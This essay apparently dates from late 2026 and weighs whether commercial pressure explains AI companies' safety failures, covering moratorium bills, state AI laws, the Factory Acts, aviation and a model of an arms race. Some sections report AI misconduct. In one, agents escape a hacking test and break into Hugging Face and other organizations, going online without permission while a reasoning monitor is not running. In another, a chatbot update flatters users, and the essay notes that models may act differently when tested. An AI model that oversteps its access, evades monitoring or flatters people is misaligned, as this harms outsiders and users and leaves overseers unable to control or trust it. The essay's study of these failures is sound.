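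According to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the halt would last until Congress passed laws to meet three conditions. The laws would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that its economic gains benefit workers as well as the owners of technology companies, and that it does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

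Once Congress passed such laws, companies could build again with no permanent limit, and they would remain private. The bill is therefore a way to force regulation rather than a plan for a smaller industry. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents it as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

According to an Associated Press report published by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Congress had not passed it by early December, and like Sanders's bill on AI shares, it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

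### Whether fewer data centres would slow dangerous AI

AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to about a sixth each year. At that rate, if hardware stayed fixed for two years, developers could still gain as much as they would from about 36 times the computing with the old algorithms.

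More hardware would add to this. O'Neill and colleagues found that the computing used to train frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, or nearly fivefold a year. The table combines their trend with the sixfold estimate. They also found that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 23 months, so the table also shows what would happen if the law let companies replace old chips in existing buildings.

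| | Gain after two years | Time to reach an 830-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and algorithms both keep growing | 830-fold | 2 years |
| Electricity fixed, but companies install better chips | 75-fold | 3.1 years |
| Hardware fixed | 36-fold | 3.8 years |
| Hardware fixed, and algorithms improve only threefold a year | 9-fold | 6.1 years |

On these figures, a complete freeze on hardware would nearly double the time developers needed, from 2 years to 3.8. The delay would be useful if governments or safety researchers had a use for the extra time, but it would not stop developers from eventually building dangerous systems.

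The delay could also be shorter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If developers are not using much more computing for each new model, a freeze on hardware constrains them less. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training.

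The best reply to this objection, shown in the last row of the table, is that algorithms would probably improve more slowly if hardware were fixed. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and both the experiments and the AI agents that now do part of the research need chips. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. With fixed hardware, each new experiment would have to take chips from another experiment or a paying customer. Nobody knows how much this would slow progress, and the threefold rate in the table is only an illustration.

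A compute limit for each model would target the danger more directly than a ban on buildings, but it would have to shrink every year. To keep capabilities at the level that 10²⁶ operations allowed at the start, a regulator would have to cut the limit to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, less than half of what Apertus needed. By then, a rule meant for the largest companies would apply to university laboratories, and inspectors would have many more computers to monitor.

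### What people would give up

Socialists who favour growth object that limits on AI would deprive people of things they need. The geographer Matthew Huber has long argued that degrowth offers little to workers who already do not have enough. The losses from limiting AI might include new medicines, or advice for people who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer. The socialist hope that AI could end drudgery also depends on building the systems that would do the work.

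Degrowth writers answer that they want to cut selectively, and only in rich countries. O'Neill and colleagues would keep specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and hold back agents that act on their own. They would use the gains from AI to pay for jobs in areas such as mental health care and education. They also suggest that very advanced AI could help a democratic socialist society plan its economy, an idea McQuillan would surely reject. Illich accepted that a society with limits might be poorer, but thought its members would be equally free.

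This answer works well for AlphaFold, which cannot be used to hack a power grid, but less well for a general model that can help both nurses and criminals. A limit on computing also does not by itself protect the most valuable uses. If demand kept growing while the number of data centres stayed the same, prices would rise. Banks and advertisers could then outbid clinics, and the owners of existing data centres would make larger profits. To prevent this, a government would have to ration computing or own enough of it to supply clinics itself.

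## Whether profit explains the safety failures of AI companies

Most of these proposals assume that commercial pressure makes AI companies careless. By late 2026 the companies' record was long enough to test this. If Marx's account of competition applies to them, they should cut safety work when a rival catches up or money runs short, and they should neglect the safety of strangers before that of customers. But AI developers have reasons to hurry besides profit. They may fear that a less careful rival will win, want their country to stay ahead of China, or want to make the discovery themselves. Some failures may also have happened because nobody knew how to prevent them.

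### How OpenAI and Anthropic became commercial

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015 and promised that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computers, far more than donors were giving, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and reportedly another $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, and in June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic filed to list on the stock market, as Schneier and Sanders recall.

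This history does not suggest that profit started the race. OpenAI's founders wanted to build very powerful AI when they had no investors and nothing to sell, and later took investors' money to pay for it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Investors may still have changed how OpenAI behaved. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May after struggling to get enough computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

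That same month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could meet its launch date, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. GPT-4o did not turn out to be catastrophically dangerous, but the company had committed to a launch date before it could know that.

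Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. By spring 2022 they had trained the first version of their model, Claude, but they used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race between AI companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a pitch to investors reported that April, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

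Anthropic held back while it had no rival on the market and hurried when it had one. Marx would have expected this, but so would someone who thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely feared leaving the field to less careful people. The company's pitch to investors does show that by 2023 the founders were offering them a lasting lead over competitors.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both published rules in 2023 about when they would hold back a dangerous model. Both later made those rules depend partly on what other developers did.

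| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any whose risk is above "high" | April 2025: may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if its models' abilities outrun its safety measures | February 2026: delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |

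As conditions of its exception, OpenAI would announce the change, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The rules Meta published in 2025 included a comparison with other tools from the start. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this rule would not cover a model that gave attackers the same help as a rival's.

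Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Staffordshire potters made a similar argument to Parliament in 1863. But Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month, so it did not loosen its promise for lack of money, and any commercial pressure behind the decision came from rivals.

Another, more innocent explanation is that companies wrote the 2023 rules before anyone knew how to measure the abilities the rules covered. Anthropic argued that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Better measurement might have justified new thresholds, but it would not explain why a company's duty to stop should depend on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

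In August 2026 Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, quoting their commitments to slow down or stop if their systems became too risky. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his appeal: "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words." The letter put little pressure on companies that had already written exceptions into their promises.

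### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It praised terrible business ideas, and in one widely shared case it congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In early May OpenAI explained that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this had weakened other training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The New York Times later reported that people in the trial were also more likely to return to this version each day.

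OpenAI's launch of a flattering model has the clearest commercial explanation of all the failures on record. The company had two signals before the launch, and it chose the one that measured popularity. Flattery doesn't help keep a country ahead of China or stop a careless rival from building superintelligence first, so neither aim explains the choice.

Ignorance also played a part, because the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch did not check for flattery. They could have, since researchers had been writing about the problem for years. A public broadcaster or a city government could make the same mistake if it judged its chatbot by user ratings, though it would have less money at stake.

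Customer complaints helped end the episode within days, which supports the view that markets reward reliable products. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model that August, many users demanded the old one back, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

### The agents that broke into other organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*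 (2026).

OpenAI already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. It ran this monitor on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the August version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. OpenAI had improved that version with hindsight, so the July version might have done less well. Without the monitor, staff connected their agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

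OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards on these tests to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack, but not to switch off a monitor, because software that only watches an agent and alerts staff does not make the agent less capable.

The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from emails described in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further protections.

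A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. A bigger difficulty for the commercial explanation is that the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no launch date depended directly on it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved, and a company that wants to sell better models next year has a reason to hurry its research this year.

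Poor organization explains some of what went wrong. One team saw an agent go online without permission in late May. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty let the test continue. When agents caused an outage in early July, the staff who handled it did not know the significance of what the first team had seen. Hospitals and ministries make mistakes like these too. OpenAI also seems to have misjudged where the danger was, since it said in August that it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads" (Fortune, 2026).

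The contrast between these tests and OpenAI's products fits the Marxist account better. ChatGPT had several protections that the internal tests lacked. OpenAI later found that giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had therefore done more to protect its customers than to protect outsiders like Hugging Face. Part of that difference arose because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but that does not explain why the tests lacked a monitor.

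The incidents at other companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic and Meta compete in the same market as OpenAI, but they also train models by similar methods and may have misunderstood those models in similar ways. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed OpenAI for weak security and careless training, and said other companies were not much better.

OpenAI reportedly later broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to senior staff elsewhere. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, the company described the staff cuts as "streamlining" before its stock-market listing. If accurate, this is unusually direct evidence of investors' influence, but OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

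### Delays that cost money

OpenAI also gave up some income that summer. In early August it slowed work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies. On 1 September OpenAI said it would limit access to Astra's advanced hacking features, and at the end of the month it dropped a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*).

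AI companies have sometimes held models back. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, when it had almost nothing to sell and no close rival. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, even though it had customers and rivals by then. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 that June is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration had asked for the restriction and wanted to approve access customer by customer.

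The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest of these to explain by profit, because a company earns nothing from a model it never releases. OpenAI was also trying to raise billions of dollars that autumn, when Marx's argument would lead us to expect the least caution.

A Marxist could reply that caution had become profitable. The attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, other states had told it to preserve documents, and another accident could have driven away customers. That may well be true, but if the threat of lawsuits can make a private company abandon a finished model, stricter liability might do a good deal for safety without changing who owns the company.

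### Executives who want a law

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

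David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A rule that makes everyone wait would keep the leaders in front and could be expensive for small companies to obey. But Musk's company was behind the other three, so he had less reason to keep the ranking as it was. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that members of Congress wanted tougher measures, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. These would probably cost the leading companies much more than a wait of two or three months.

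Such calls are weak evidence that the companies care about more than profit, though people sometimes cite them as proof. A company that cares only about profit might also want its rivals to slow down with it. Altman told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). His actions when a rival refuses to wait will be better evidence than this statement.

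### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these motives can produce the same behaviour, so a case is most useful where they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Case it explains well | Case it explains badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Companies neglect precautions that customers will not pay for | The flattering update | The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Fear of a less careful rival | Developers hurry when such a rival is close, even if they have nothing to sell | The founding of OpenAI | The flattering update |
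| National security | Companies hurry when China catches up, and their government encourages them | None of these clearly | The government's request to slow GPT-5.6 |
| Scientific ambition | Researchers press on with models that nobody plans to sell | The research model behind the Hugging Face breach | The two-week training halt |
| Ignorance | New kinds of failure take developers by surprise | The agents' unplanned cooperation | The warnings that executives set aside |

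Profit and fear of a careless rival are the hardest explanations to separate, because both make a company hurry when a competitor is close, and both give it a reason to want a law that binds everyone. But two careful developers should join forces if they fear only careless rivals, whereas they may keep competing if they want profit. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the board asked Anthropic about a merger, and Amodei reportedly declined. The two companies have competed ever since. Profit could explain this, but so could pride or distrust, especially since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they doubted its approach to safety.

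National security probably has less effect on any particular launch than on what executives believe would be lost by stopping. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, warned that a "zero-sum mentality" towards China makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety. Someone with that mentality would also have an excuse for rushing to make money, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was behind the rush.

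Scientific ambition can also lead people to build dangerous technology, and it is older than the AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible, used to answer questions about its dangers by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He would say that when something is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The best test of whether profit explains the safety failures would be a frontier laboratory with no revenue to protect, but Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that sells nothing, has published too little about its work for a comparison.

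AI companies' ignorance is partly a result of how they choose to learn. David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, wrote that the company relies on trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), he wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. The researcher Robert Trager told Fortune (2025) that gradual release works best when each version differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's models.

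Trial and error suits a company that needs income, because the company can sell a model while it finds the faults. A public laboratory would not depend on sales, so it could look for more faults before release. But it might also choose trial and error, since some faults appear only when millions of people use a model. Its staff would be just as surprised as a company's by a kind of failure nobody had seen before.

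## Whether regulation could work while companies stay private

The claim that only non-commercial control can make AI safe depends on whether governments could make AI companies safe without taking them over. Marx provides some of the best evidence that they could. In the same chapter of *Capital* in which he says that capital ignores workers' health unless society compels it not to, he describes how the British Parliament eventually did so.

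### The Factory Acts

Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and factory owners ignored them. The Act of 1833 created factory inspectors. It limited textile workers under 13 to eight hours a day and those under 18 to 12, but employers could spread these hours over a 15-hour day. Employers started and stopped each child at different times, which they called a relay system, so an inspector who found a child at work in the evening could not tell how long the child had worked that day.

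In 1844 Parliament tried to end the relays by counting everyone's hours from the time the first child or teenager started work, according to a public clock. An 1847 law cut the day to ten hours for women and teenagers. Mill owners brought back the relays, and local magistrates, some of whom owned mills, let them. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge asked an inspector to approve a relay scheme, and the inspector refused. Eskrigge later sat as a magistrate in the trial of another spinner who had used the same scheme, and helped acquit him. He then introduced the scheme in his own mill.

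After angry meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, Parliament passed a compromise in 1850. Women and teenagers could work slightly more than ten hours on most days, but only between six in the morning and six in the evening, so inspectors could easily see who was breaking the law. Marx writes that the regulated industries then grew rapidly while their workers' health recovered, and that owners who had fought the laws boasted of the contrast with unregulated trades. A law soon covered the Staffordshire potters who had asked for one.

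The mills stayed private throughout, so this history supports compulsion but doesn't show that public ownership was necessary. It also suggests that a law on AI would need, among other things, a budget for inspectors and rules as easy to check as a clock. But Marx thought the laws passed only because workers fought for them, with help from Tory landowners who wanted revenge on the manufacturers over free trade. The struggle took half a century, which would be far too slow for AI. A mill could also still make a profit with a shorter working day, whereas an AI company may have to give up its best product.

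### The investors' veto

The sociologist Fred Block gives a reason to expect weak laws in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin reprinted. Block argues that capitalists don't consciously run the state, but that politicians need a healthy economy, which depends largely on private investors. A slump reduces tax revenue and loses politicians elections. If investors dislike a government's plans and hold back their money, unemployment rises and the government becomes unpopular. This gives investors a veto, even if each of them is only trying to avoid a loss. Block considers lobbying and campaign donations secondary, calling them "the icing on the cake".

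The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) illustrates it with a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Unemployment or a sluggish economy follows automatically as punishment, without anyone having to organize it.

The argument applies well to AI. Financiers planned to invest $700 billion in the industry in 2026, which is more than 2% of American GDP. If a strict law halved that investment, spending worth about 1% of GDP would disappear, although part of the loss would fall on foreign chipmakers. A law that only made companies publish their safety plans would hardly affect investment. If Block is right, governments will require AI companies to report dangers but will avoid stopping profitable models.

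Investors would object to nationalization even more than to regulation. Block describes how left-wing governments such as Salvador Allende's in Chile lose investors' confidence, run into an economic crisis and fall before they can take over the economy. If investors can block a law on AI testing, they can probably block the expropriation of OpenAI. Socialists can reply that a takeover has to succeed only once, because the government then controls the investment, whereas a regulator faces the same pressure every year. That is a good reason to prefer public ownership where it is achievable, but it does not show that regulation must fail.

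Block also explains that governments sometimes pass major reforms anyway, either because workers threaten enough disorder to outweigh investors' displeasure or because a war or depression weakens investors' veto. A government that sees AI as a national security issue may also worry less about investors.

### California's veto and its later law

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have held AI developers responsible for critical harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Google and other companies lobbied hard against it, arguing that it would delay useful inventions.

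The law professor Katharina Pistor, writing for Project Syndicate (2024), takes the veto as a sign that governments willingly hand control of AI to companies that exist to make money for shareholders. She compares the industry's argument to that of oil companies, which used uncertainty about climate change to resist rules even though their own research had confirmed the danger. She finds the governments' willingness puzzling because the companies depend on the state. For example, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein data that publicly funded scientists had collected.

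The veto shows that Newsom sided with the companies, but not that he had to. A year later he signed a different AI safety bill, SB 53. But SB 53 mainly requires transparency and leaves out the shutdown rule, as Block's theory would predict. New York also weakened its bill. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

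### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who writes the laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wanted stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million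 against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms, according to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs put into competitive races went to losing candidates.

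Technology companies may get more for their money in state politics, which fewer people follow. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that the industry supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races. Spending on those races passed $128 million by the end of October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

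These results count against the simple view that AI companies can buy the laws they want, and they show that the companies do not all want the same laws. But campaign money can work without winning elections if legislators avoid proposing a strict bill for fear of facing a well-funded opponent. And if Block is right that donations are only a secondary source of business power, investors could keep their veto even if every candidate they fund loses.

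### Regulatory capture

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. The regulator relies on them for information and may hire experts who have worked for them or hope to do so later. This worry extends beyond the left. The free-market economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A ministry that owned an AI laboratory would also depend on the laboratory's engineers for information, though they would have no shareholders to please.

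Companies can also influence a law before there is a regulator to capture. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress and thought it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Anthropic usually asks for stricter rules than its rivals do, so the draft is a reason not to let even the most cautious company write the rules. A month later, however, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan that would let the government block risky training.

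Campaigners have tried to keep the companies from setting the rules. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies have persuaded governments that regulation harms innovation, partly by citing a race with China.

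### What existing rules can stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes similar duties in New York from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

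None of these laws lets a state stop a company from training or releasing a model. The fines are also tiny compared with the companies' revenue. In mid-2026 Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every 11 minutes. Suppose obeying a rule costs a company $100 million in delayed sales, and the company expects a 50% chance of being caught if it disobeys. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for obeying to be cheaper (½ × 200 = 100). Lawsuits and lost customers might deter a company more than the fine does.

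SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Laws that require reports can help others learn from such an accident, but only after it happens. An independent auditor might have prevented this one by noticing that OpenAI's monitor did not cover its hacking tests.

The federal government has gone further with less legal basis. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing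 in practice.

The government took two valuable products off the market without owning a share in the company that made them. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that governments cannot restrain private AI companies. The withdrawal did not scare investors away for long, since Anthropic's stock-market listing that November set a record. Block could reply that a withdrawal of less than three weeks hardly tested investors' patience.

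Export controls were a poor model for safety regulation because they deal with who gets access to a product and do little about dangerous tests inside an American laboratory. The Information reported that the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Without published standards, companies cannot know what they must do to pass, and the public cannot tell whether officials are preventing a disaster, punishing a company they dislike or helping one they favour.

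### The proposals before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three plans that would give such powers a proper legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

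| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No model, though it can fine a company that breaks its reporting duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No model, though it can fine a company as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No model, though auditors may expose faults |
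| Commerce Department order | Models restored in July 2026 | Access to a finished model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The release of any advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Dangerous models, and too rapid a growth in capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the causes that Marxists identify. The draft would limit how fast capabilities grow for all the American competitors at once. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. A company that had to pay for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would have a financial reason to protect third parties.

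A company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most a tenth of that, so liability alone would give them too little reason to prevent it. For the largest dangers, the power to block a model in advance matters more than liability.

None of the three proposals is law, and they face the same January deadline as Sanders's bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in mid-2028. Meanwhile, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

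### The example of aviation

Commercial aviation is the usual counterexample to the claim that private companies cannot be safe. American airlines are private and have competed on fares and routes since 1978. Yet between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

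Strict rules, along with better technology, have done much to make flying safer. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design of an airliner before it carries passengers, and can ground every plane of a given type. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and publishes the causes. The industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because people were afraid to fly.

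Competition and regulatory capture have still caused disasters. Boeing hurried to update its 737 after its rival Airbus launched a more efficient plane, and the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. American regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing. A socialist can fairly blame commercial pressure for those deaths, but the airline industry remained private and far safer than when the state set its fares.

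AI lacks several of the conditions that allowed regulation to make private airlines safe. A plane crash endangers the airline's own customers, so an airline with a bad safety record loses business, but many victims of an AI accident would not be the company's customers. Aircraft engineers also aim to keep any failure that would destroy the plane below about one in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate the rate from tests of the parts. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, which may behave differently when it detects a test.

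Timing also makes AI harder to regulate than aviation. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. A plane also poses little danger until it flies, but OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations before the company had released the main model involved. An AI regulator would therefore have to supervise training and internal tests as well as products.

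Aviation also became safe over decades as investigators learned from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Regulators could not learn this way if the first serious AI accident could kill millions.

Most of these gaps would remain under public ownership. A state laboratory would not know how to calculate a model's chance of failure either, and it could not safely learn from catastrophes. It could spend longer on testing, but a regulator with the power to block training could make private companies do the same. Companies' weak incentive to protect people who are not their customers is the gap that comes most directly from commerce, and liability could narrow it without a change of owner.

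## Whether states would race as companies do

If a government took over the AI companies, they would no longer face pressure from shareholders for profit, but the government would have an army, intelligence services and foreign rivals. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Critics of the socialist case say that nationalization would at best end the race among companies, and that governments would keep racing for power or security. Some add that even under a communist world government, research groups would compete for money and prestige.

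These critics agree with Marx that competition makes people careless. They just don't think it takes capitalism to produce the competition.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

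Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

A simplified case with two equally capable teams shows why they cut corners. If both take full care, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e) = 1 − e/2

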